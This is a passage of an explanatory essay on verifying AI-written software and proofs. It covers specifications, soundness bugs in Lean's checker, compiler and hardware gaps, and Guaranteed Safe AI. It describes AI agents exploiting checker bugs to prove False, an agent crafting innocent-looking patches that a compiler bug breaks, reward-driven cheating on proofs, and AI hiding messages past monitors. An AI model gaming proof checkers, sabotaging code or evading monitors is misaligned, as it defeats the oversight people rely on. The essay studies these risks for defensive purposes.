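Mutation testing instead breaks the program deliberately, and verification should then fail if the specification is strong enough. *Spec-Harness* (2026) applies this to a function that swaps the case of a letter. An AI-written specification required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, and allowed any result for other inputs. It scored 0.36, while an exact specification scored 0.94. An empty specification, which allows everything, still scored 0.09 because the verifier couldn't prove an unrelated range check in one altered program. The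 score helps compare specifications, but it doesn't identify the clause that needs fixing.

Another check is to have two people or agents write specifications $S_1$ and $S_2$ separately, and then try to prove

$$S_1(x, y) \iff S_2(x, y)$$

for every input $x$ and output $y$. If they differ, a solver can often find an example. Suppose one sorting specification allows the program to drop repeated values and the other doesn't. The input 2, 2 then separates them, and a person can say which answer is right without reading either formula. This works only if the mistakes are independent. Two copies of the same AI model may misread a requirement in the same way.

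None of these checks helps if an agent can change the specification afterwards. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) counted a proof as a success only after checking that the AI model had not altered the code or the given conditions. For libsignal, Chaudhuri and colleagues used separate agents for the specification and the proofs, and accepted a proof only if Lean had checked it against the approved specification. Agents that cannot change a specification still need a way to report that it looks wrong, because a mistake in it could otherwise keep them searching for an impossible proof.

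### How much people can review

The table compares what people would have to read for three verified systems and for Linux. Reading times are based on a guess of 100 lines an hour for careful reading. The Linux row is based on the assumption that Linux would have the same ratio of specification length to code length as seL4.

| System | What people must read | Lines | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Abstract specification | 4,900 | 49 |
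| xv6 | Definitions behind the main theorem, and the processor model | 25,839 | 258 |
| libsignal | Specifications and processor model | About 26,000 | 260 |
| Linux | Full specification | 17.7 million | 177,000 |

One person could read seL4's specification in little more than a week. Reading one for Linux would take about 100 person-years, and writing it at the seL4 team's pace would take about 2,100 person-years. Even seL4's specification is more than half as long as its C code, so a full specification doesn't spare reviewers much reading. But it changes less often than the code, because a faster implementation can still meet the same specification.

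Reviewers can save a lot of effort by reusing specifications. Thousands of programs can use the same processor model, and one definition of memory safety works for all C code. People could therefore review full specifications for components about the size of seL4 and rely on general properties such as memory safety for most of Linux. Those properties would rule out many attacks, but they wouldn't show that a file system saves the right data.

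## What every proof takes on trust

Even when a specification is correct, a proof that the software meets it may fail to protect users. Proof checkers have accepted false proofs, compilers have changed what programs do, and processors have behaved differently from the models used in proofs.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean accepted the proof and reported that it used no axioms. So did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

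The proof was worthless because it exploited a bug in Lean's proof checker. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes de Moura's explanation at length. In Lean, a proof is an expression whose type is the statement it proves, so checking a proof means checking types.

1. A Lean data type can have a parameter that none of its fields uses.
2. If such a type appeared inside the definition of another type, the checker built a simplified copy of the definition. The unused parameter disappeared from the copy.
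3. The checker examined only the copy, so it never looked at what had been in that position.
4. Kumar's proof hid an ill-formed expression there and used it to prove "False", from which any statement follows.

Nanoda did check that position, but an unrelated bug made it accept one kind of ill-formed expression, including the hidden one. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so only an outdated copy accepted the proof. The Lean team posted its own fix an hour after the report.

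A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Lean's (2026) release notes from July and August list eight soundness bugs in Lean, five in the notes for version 4.33.0 and three in the notes for version 4.33.1. AI models helped people find or exploit at least five of them. The table shows nanoda's results on four of the eight.

| Flaw in Lean's checker | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
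|---|---|
| Skipped an unused parameter | Only an old version, because of its own bug |
| Gave answers about equality that depended on earlier questions | No |
| Failed to reject an expression whose type it couldn't work out | Yes |
| Let a 32-bit counter wrap around, which could free memory still in use | No |

The second flaw was in how the checker reused earlier answers to save time. Lean's equality test never wrongly reports that two expressions are equal, but it sometimes misses an equality. It might recognise that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail on A and C. The checker stored the first two answers and combined them, so its answer about A and C depended on whether it had already compared the other two pairs. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two separate proofs of False. The fourth flaw was an ordinary memory bug, which is a kind of error people use Lean to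 rule out.

Separately written checkers therefore help, but they aren't fully independent. One of them, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug because its developers had copied that part of the official design. Lean 4.36.0 includes a command that runs a proof through Lean's own checker and four separately written ones, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a proof of False.

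A bug in a proof checker affects only proofs that rely on the bug. People can identify those proofs by rerunning existing ones through the repaired checker.

### Four questions about an AI-written proof

Most misleading proofs don't need a bug in the checker. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, runs the Xena Project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI:

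1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official checker?

Answering the first question can take an expert reader. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The statement of another AI-proved theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

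The second question can be hard to answer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, because a Lean file can run programs while it compiles and could delete the user's files.

For the third question, Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem. Most proofs need at most three standard ones. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how an additional axiom can let a false proof through. Lean can prove some statements by compiling and running a calculation, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. The compiled version of one text function didn't match its definition. For a request for one byte at an enormous position, the definition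 gave an empty string and the compiled code gave the whole text. This mismatch made it possible to prove that an empty string was not empty, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from that contradiction in a few lines. Lean marked the proof as correct, but the axiom list included an extra entry for the compiled calculation. Lean's developers removed the mismatch within five days.

Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, tried six tricks in small files, five of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. All six files compiled. The axiom list revealed two of the tricks, an added axiom and an unfinished proof. A third file, which switched off the checker, had a clean axiom list but failed when another program rechecked the stored proof. The other three passed every automatic test because their proofs were valid and only their definitions were misleading. One used a number system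 containing only 0, where 2 + 2 and 5 are the same number.

Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI, checked the 26 Lean files behind its own pages against the four questions. Six checkers accepted every file. But two files no longer compiled with the latest Lean, eight theorems used an axiom that their pages had ruled out, and thirteen descriptions overstated what the files proved. These overstatements were the most common problem, and no checker can detect them.

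### The runtime under lean-zip

A correct theorem about a Lean program still relies on Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, the AI-written compression library. The author deleted the theorems and documentation so that the attacking Claude agent wouldn't know the code had been verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, tried 105.8 million inputs, and found two faults, both outside the proofs.

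The first was in the runtime. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$, with the extra 24 for a header. A crafted ZIP file of only 156 bytes can claim to contain an entry of $2^{64}-1$ bytes, and then

$$(24 + 2^{64} - 1) \bmod 2^{64} = 23$$

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and allowed a read of up to $2^{64}-1$ bytes. Lean's logic puts no such limit on the size of a byte array, so no theorem about lean-zip could have revealed the overflow. The author reported the bug, and someone proposed a fix.

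The second fault was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which no theorem covers. The code tried to allocate as much memory as the file's header specified, and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the size in the header with the size of the file.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code. This is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs.

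### When the compiler changes the program

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the developers of LLVM, the compiler framework that Rust uses, fixed at least 124 bugs that could silently make Rust programs behave incorrectly. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) studies how such bugs affect zero-knowledge virtual machines, which produce a short cryptographic proof that a particular binary ran correctly. This is different from a proof of correctness, but a proof about source code has the same weakness, because a compiler bug can make the binary behave differently from the source.

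The researchers first looked for accidental damage. They built 13 existing programs with faulty and repaired compilers, which gave 552 pairs of binaries. The binaries were identical in 447 pairs and differed only in layout in nine more. The remaining 96 pairs gave the same results on every input the researchers tried.

Deliberate damage was much easier. An AI agent searched for patches that looked like ordinary improvements and were correct as source code, but that a known compiler bug would break. It succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at a median cost of about \$40 per project.

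One patch contained a faster way to change the brightness of a photo. It stored the change as an 8-bit number, which can range from −128 to 127. Since 128 doesn't fit, negating −128 gives −128. The patch used this to recognise −128 and pass it to the older code. The faulty compiler assumed that the negation couldn't wrap around, so the check missed −128. The new code then darkened the photo by 0, and the system would have certified the original photo as the darkened one. A proof that the patch was correct would have succeeded, because the source code was correct.

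Updating the compiler fixes the known bugs. A verified compiler such as CompCert, or a proof about the binary like those for seL4 and xv6, also guards against unknown ones.

### The dispute over libcrux

Most deployed programs combine verified and unverified code, and users may not know which parts are verified. In February 2026 this caused a public quarrel over libcrux, the cryptographic library that Firefox and Signal use. Cryspen, where Bhargavan is chief research scientist, develops libcrux. The critic was Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, who had worked with Bhargavan on the TLS 1.3 proofs.

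Kobeissi's company published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries, besides one that someone else had reported. In one of the five, a 32-bit message counter wrapped around to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The program then reused numbers that must never repeat, which could let an attacker forge or read messages.

Cryspen replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". It attributed one flaw to a fallback for a processor-specific instruction and another to an unverified wrapper around HACL*. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* says the reply ignored the other four flaws and presents three more errors.

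The clearest is in the specification of ML-KEM, which has to expand a compressed number $y$ of $d$ bits by multiplying it by $3329/2^d$ and rounding. To round a division by $N$, a program adds $N/2$ before dividing, so the correct formula is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

The first error was that the specification had 1664 in place of $2^{d-1}$. The constant 1664 is correct for the opposite operation, which divides by 3329, but here it makes the specification give 832 instead of 0 when $d = 1$ and $y = 0$. The second error was a missing step in the specification of encryption. The third was a false lemma that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit in one bit.

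The Rust code was correct in all three places. F*, the proof tool, should have rejected the false lemma, but the default build accepted that module's proofs without checking them. It also skipped the proof that would have compared the code with the faulty specification. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed both modules as fully verified.

Cryspen's sentence is defensible if "verified code" means only code whose proofs someone had checked. But its documentation used "verified" more broadly, and Kobeissi's charge is well founded on that point. Symbolic Software sells competing services, but readers can confirm the constants and build settings in the public source code. Fixing the problem requires correcting the three errors and making the automatic build check every proof.

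### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs of this kind. Some made servers crash or return wrong results to clients.

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, files and clients | 11 |
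| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The unverified connecting code is usually a small part of a system, but the proofs assume that it passes on every message and file correctly. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test these assumptions, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### Hardware that differs from the model

Coopersmith (2026) points out in *Re*, a reply on a security mailing list, that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that researchers revealed in 2018. Both come from speculation, in which a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts doing it early.

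The buffer program from the first section has a proof that it never reads outside its buffer. Suppose that it also uses each byte it reads to look something up in a table. An attacker could then use Spectre as follows:

1. The attacker runs the loop many times, so the processor learns to expect another pass.
2. At the end of the buffer, the processor guesses that the loop will continue and reads the next byte, which may be part of a secret.
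3. It uses that byte to look up an entry in the table, which brings the entry into the cache, a small store of recently used memory.
4. The processor finds that its guess was wrong and discards the results, but the entry stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times reads of the table. The fastest entry reveals the byte.

The proof is still valid because its model of the processor doesn't include speculation. Programmers can repair the code by adding an instruction that stops speculation after a bounds check. Meltdown let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory, and kernel developers responded by removing most of the kernel's memory from the page tables used while those programs run.

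Many models, including seL4's, also omit ordinary timing, so proofs that use them can't rule out leaks like KyberSlash. Memory can also fail physically. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. If one of those bits is in a page table, the program may gain access to memory that a verified kernel had denied it. Error-correcting memory makes this harder but not impossible. Testing a model against real hardware, as the xv6 project did, catches mismatches only in the behaviours tested.

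### How often verified code fails

Nobody seems to have compared the multi-year failure rates of verified and ordinary programs that do the same job. The closest evidence is the number of bugs that verification removes. Defects found in seL4 before its proof was complete came to 18 per thousand lines of code, compared with 1.5 in the much older xv6 kernel.

Verified code has almost no bugs of the kind its proof covers. Random tests found none in CompCert's verified passes, and Fonseca and colleagues found none in the verified protocols. The libcrux vulnerabilities that Cryspen explained were outside the verified code. No program in these cases violated a checked theorem whose assumptions all held.

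Whole systems fail much more often than this suggests, because their unverified parts have bugs at roughly the normal rate. If bugs were spread evenly, verifying 90 percent of a system would remove at most 90 percent of them. Judging by Fonseca's count, the unverified part may include some of the riskiest code, because that part handles files and messages from outside.

### A prover that searches for flaws

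These failure rates are for provers that aren't trying to cheat. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the official checker in all of Lean 3's history. People writing honest proofs rarely produce the strange expressions that expose such a bug. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) imagined a contractor who fakes the verification of an operating system, and wrote that designing proof assistants against such cheats "smacks of paranoia". An AI model rewarded for accepted proofs now has much the same incentive to cheat as that contractor.

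Suppose an agent has to prove a program correct, but the program has a bug, so the theorem is false. Every proof that the checker accepts must then exploit a flaw. If each attempt has a small chance $p$ of doing so, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$ of one in a million, a million attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Reinforcement learning raises $p$ by rewarding each success. In the compiler study, existing programs never visibly triggered the known bugs, but an agent looking for them succeeded in more than half of the projects.

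Using several checkers protects less against this kind of search than against accidents. If two checkers fail independently and by chance, the probability that both accept the same false proof is the product of two small numbers. But an attacker can find one flaw in each and combine them, as in the Collatz proof. De Moura, quoted in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), expects more such cases.

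Experts disagree about whether people would notice a flawed proof. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two verification practitioners, Max and Thomas, bet \$256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will fool experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours within a year. Max expects it to, because training against a checker produces models that cheat, and a model trained to get past both the checker and its monitors could probably fool people too. Thomas thinks an exploit needs unusual code and will look odd under some kind of inspection. For example, Lean immediately rejected the malformed Collatz definition when someone wrote it out as ordinary Lean source.

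Thomas is probably right about short proofs, which experts can inspect closely. He concedes that a small exploit inside a huge proof is "a completely different story". Nobody will read the 180 million lines that OSS-Verify's agents wrote, so proofs of that size depend almost entirely on automatic defences.

One of these is Comparator, a Lean tool that compiles an untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data. It compares the theorem with a trusted copy, allows only listed axioms and has the checker examine the result. This stops most of the tricks above, but Lean's (2026) notes for version 4.32.2 warn that the Collatz bug could be exploited even through Comparator. Users can add nanoda as a second checker, but the sample settings in Lean's documentation leave it off. For important proofs, they should turn it on and keep both checkers up to date.

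A small checker with its own correctness proof is a stronger defence, because an attacker has to find a flaw in the machine that runs it or in the proof's assumptions. Proofs about binaries also remove the compiler as a target.

The easiest defence is to publish what a proof assumes. Klaus ends the account of the Binder proof with a section called "What this doesn't prove", which lists the parts of the driver that the theorem leaves out and an axiom it relies on. Testers can check each item on such a list, much as Fonseca's tool did when it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

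## From correct software to safety claims

A safety claim is a claim that deploying a system will not cause unacceptable harm. A theorem about a program supports such a claim only together with a list of other things that must go right. If $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ are the items on that list, one of them being that the program meets its specification, the argument has the form

$$A_1 \land A_2 \land \cdots \land A_n \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{no unacceptable harm}$$

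If harm occurs, at least one of the assumptions must have failed. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

$$\Pr[\text{harm}] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr[A_i \text{ fails}]$$

This is true even when one event makes several assumptions fail together. A proof can bring one term of the sum close to zero, but it leaves most of the others unchanged.

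### An infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose an AI agent writes the control software for one. A nurse enters the drug's concentration $c$ in milligrams per millilitre and the flow $r$ in millilitres per hour, and the hospital sets a maximum dose $L$ for each drug. The agent proves that whenever the pump is running, after any sequence of key presses and sensor readings,

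$$c \times r \le L$$

The figures below are invented for illustration. They give the number of times each assumption fails in a million infusions.

| Assumption | Tests only | With the proof | With the proof and a barcode scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program meets its specification | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| The compiler, processor and proof tools work | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| The specified dose limits are right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
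| The motor and sensors work | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The nurse enters the right drug, concentration and flow | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| The patient reacts as the limits assume | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nobody tampers with the pump | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Upper limit on harm | 920 | 721 | 271 |

The proof removes every bug in the program, but the limit on harm falls by only 22 percent. The second row rises slightly because users now depend on the proof checker too.

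The largest remaining term is the nurse's mistakes. Suppose the bag contains 5 milligrams per millilitre and the nurse enters 1. To give 2 milligrams an hour, the nurse sets the flow to 2 millilitres an hour, and the patient receives 10 milligrams an hour. If $L$ is 4, the theorem is still true, because $c$ is the concentration the nurse typed, not the concentration in the bag. A scanner that reads the concentration from the label prevents most of these mistakes, but it doesn't help if the label is wrong.

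Redundancy can shrink a term much further. If a separate sensor stops the pump in 99 out of 100 cases when the flow is wrong, the 60 motor and sensor failures become 0.6 dangerous ones. As with proof checkers, this works only if the pump and the separate sensor fail independently, but a flat battery could disable both.

The sum is also useless if the list is incomplete. The theorem above limits overdoses, but a pump that stops delivering a heart drug can kill a patient while every assumption in the table holds. The specification must therefore also require the pump to either deliver the drug or sound an alarm. Engineers find such omissions mainly by studying accidents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009. In one kind of software fault, the pump registered a single key press as several. A proof would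 catch this only if its model of the keypad allowed for contacts that bounce.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed making arguments of this kind for AI systems that act in the world. The approach has three parts. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a yes-or-no theorem.

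For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked list of rules about collisions, traffic law and comfort. The world model would cover roads, weather, other drivers and the car's own parts. A backup system would enforce a smaller set of core rules when the car meets conditions outside the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify confidence in powerful AI systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got round its precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that a car that drives a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37 percent chance of completing that drive without trouble. It would take about three million trouble-free miles to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is lower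 than that, and the result would hold only if other drivers kept behaving the same way.

They grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
| 1 | Learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against scientists' models | Plain language that an AI system interprets | Standard tests |
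| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic that uses learned definitions of human concepts | Fuzzing from outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | Fuzzing that also watches internal states |
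| 6 | | Handwritten rules for broad properties | Search that would eventually cover every case |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | The same search, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | A known limit on what the search has missed so far |
| 9 | | | A proved limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | A proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The largest software proofs reach level 9 and avoid many of the difficulties of world models. For example, a proof that a server is memory-safe on every possible message needs no description of the people who send messages, though it still needs a model of the processor.

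For systems that do need a world model, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for its errors. If it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps is really safe with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n \;\ge\; 1 - n\epsilon$$

The right-hand side again sums the assumptions, one per step. Suppose $\epsilon$ is one in a million and the system takes one step a second. The guarantee is then about 92 percent for a day and practically zero for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and switching it to a safe mode if nobody can verify it again. But repeating the proof with the same world model wouldn't reduce the accumulated risk, so new observations have to correct the model.

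### The case for proof as the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a much stronger argument. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any task, and think proof is the only way to guarantee control over it. No AI system can do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes, and cheap hardware can check a proof that only a superhuman system could find.

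They would build these checks into equipment:

1. A program arrives with a proof that it meets certain rules. This is proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula developed in the 1990s.
2. The processor checks the proof and refuses to run the program if the check fails.
3. Drones, laboratory machines and chip factories similarly demand a proof before acting. Tegmark and Omohundro call these rules "provable contracts".
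4. Higher-level rules control who may change the contracts, for example by a vote.

In their example, terrorists want an AI system to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. The design program, the processors it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage. They compare this to drug regulation, in which a company must show that a drug is safe before selling it.

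Tegmark and Omohundro's central argument is sound if the proof checker is correct and the model matches the world, but it doesn't show that proof is the only path to safety. They say that without a proof of safety, hostile AGIs will very likely find vulnerabilities. But a system can be secure without a proof, and a proof can leave out the weakness an attacker uses, as proofs about software did with the processor flaw behind Spectre. The plan also requires nearly every maker of powerful chips to take part, since one that sold unrestricted processors would let attackers avoid the checks.

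### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers formally checked the onboard software for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the parachute, the atmosphere or the landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 to about 40 percent.

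Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, which allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. A model consisting only of the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is vague but can be true, and it may be enough to prove that a part won't melt.

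A proof can cover a range of starting points, just as the pump's theorem covers every sequence of key presses. For many machines, this answers Dickson's objection about initial data. Dickson points out that Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data, so nobody could measure a whole person as the starting point of a simulation.

Braking distance shows how the method works and where it can fail. A car travelling at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 30 metres per second on a dry road, with $a = 6$ m/s², that is 75 metres. A neural network can drive without restriction while a simple monitor checks that the clear road ahead is longer than this, plus a margin for the distance the car travels before the next check. Otherwise, a backup controller brakes. Ammann describes a general version of this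 design, in which the proof only has to show that the backup can still recover over the next few steps. On ice, with $a = 1.5$ m/s², the car needs 300 metres. The theorem then doesn't hold for the real car unless the monitor detects the ice or always assumes it, which would make the car very slow.

#### Biology

Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers to make only designs that have been proved safe for people. Dickson replies that this would require simulating a virus inside a body of 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing library, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

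Ammann proposes proving something simpler, that a virus can't enter human cells. A verifier could check each protein the virus encodes against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect people. Because this check overapproximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that the calculation is beyond present methods. A sequence that passed the check could also still be harmful. Dickson mentions DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells, and a virus can destroy crops without entering a human cell.

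A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, which is less than Dickson assumes. That goal is much more realistic. A manufacturer could prove that the control software refuses every sequence on a list. The proof would not cover sequences missing from the list, or customers who order harmless-looking fragments and join them later.

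#### People and society

Some harms are hard even to state. Dickson's example is a chatbot that must not misinform people. A genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, and the chatbot's developer can't know who will read an answer or what they will do with it.

A reader who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could make a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The easy way is to assume that people may do anything. This works for the pump, because a dose limit can hold however often the patient presses a button. For a chatbot, though, almost any answer could lead to harm if readers may respond in any way, so the verifier would have to reject almost every answer. Overapproximation is therefore useful when a system can limit the consequences whatever people do.

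Ammann largely accepts this and doesn't think the approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. The table gives examples of what someone might prove about several kinds of system.

| System | Possible theorem | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Network server | Memory-safe on every message | Faulty hardware and missing requirements |
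| Infusion pump | The dose never exceeds a limit | Whether the limit suits this patient |
| Electrical grid | Voltage stays in range if demand and faults stay within limits | Events outside those limits |
| Self-driving car | The car can always stop within the clear road its sensors report | Ice and objects the sensors miss |
| DNA synthesiser | The software refuses listed sequences | Harmful sequences that nobody listed |
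| Chatbot | The chatbot can use only permitted tools | Whether its answers mislead people |

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the framework only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and why. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world and that this one makes them explicit. Both are right. The list of assumptions is valuable even without a proof, and for a chatbot it may be all that anyone can produce. For a pump or a server, a proof also removes an assumption from the list.

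The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought its help with modelling and specification would come too late. The large proofs of 2026 fit that prediction, although agents have also improved at writing specifications. The proofs are weaker evidence about world models, because there is no manual for human behaviour as there is for a processor.

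### Software, boundaries and neural networks

"Provably safe AI" can refer to proofs about three things. One is ordinary software that an AI system wrote. A proof about this software doesn't depend on the system's motives or abilities, because the checker examines only the result. Hatfield-Dodds supports this work but says it can't replace research on making AI systems themselves safe. He doesn't expect explicit software to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will go on using neural networks for them.

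#### A boundary around an AI system

A second object of proof is a fixed boundary that limits what an AI system can do. Suppose a neural network chooses a dose $d_t \ge 0$ for an infusion pump every minute, and the patient must never receive more than $D$ in an hour. A small program between the network and the motor delivers

$$u_t = \min\!\left(d_t,\; D - \sum_{j=1}^{59} u_{t-j}\right)$$

If $D$ is 6 milligrams, the patient received 5.8 in the last 59 minutes and the network outputs 0.5, the program delivers 0.2. The new hourly total, which is the last 59 doses plus $u_t$, can't exceed $D$. The amount available is never negative, because the previous hour's total was also at most $D$. This two-sentence proof applies to any network, including one that an attacker has installed. The network can still harm the patient by withholding the drug, or by giving a dose below $D$ that is too high for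 that person.

Companies now sell services that restrict what AI agents can do. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language* reports that Amazon's AgentCore does this with written policies, and that Amazon used Lean to prove the policy language correct. Byron Cook of Amazon says the scariest failures come from policy gaps that permit something the designers never intended, and that formal verification eliminates this risk.

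That claim is too strong. A correct policy language enforces a bad policy exactly as written. If a shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to £100, the agent can issue 50 refunds of £99, or £4,950 in all, without breaking the rule. The shop needed a limit on the total, like the pump's. The boundary also has to cover every route to the money, because an agent that can log in to the bank directly can bypass the policy.

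Long outputs are harder to confine than payments, because an AI system could hide a message or a harmful side effect in a design that passes every check. Ammann suggests giving the AI system only problems that provably have one solution. The AI system can then either give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. Few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer, and Ammann would also accept a looser limit on how much choice the AI system has.

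#### The network itself

The third object of proof is the neural network. Many networks consist largely of units that compute $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of their inputs. Consider a tiny one with a single input $x$ between 0 and 2:

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1. A quick method tracks the range of each part. The first part lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between −1 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the bound. An exact method splits the problem at $x = 1$, where the second unit switches on. If $x \le 1$, then $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x > 1$, then $y = x - (x - 1) = 1$. Each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so verifiers combine the two methods and split only when the ranges are too wide for a proof.

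In 2017, a tool called Reluplex verified properties of experimental neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. One property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of speed and distance. By 2022, an annual competition for these tools included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The tools checked very narrow properties of the classifier, such as whether changing a few pixels of a particular picture could change its label.

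Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is "wildly larger" than verification tools can usefully handle, though he gives no measured limit. Many proofs also treat a network's rounded numbers as exact, so their results can be wrong for the real network.

Faster tools wouldn't solve the problem of what to prove. "Changing these pixels doesn't change the label" can be stated formally, but nobody has a formal statement of "this model doesn't deceive its users". Tegmark and Omohundro accept that language models are too messy to verify easily. They hope to extract the useful algorithms from networks and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs, but nobody appears to have done this for a capable language model.

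Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system instead of each neural network in it. It is hard to define correct recognition of a pedestrian, but easier to define a collision. A proof that the system avoids collisions still needs an assumption about how often the recognition network fails, and at present that rate comes from tests.

### ARIA's change of direction

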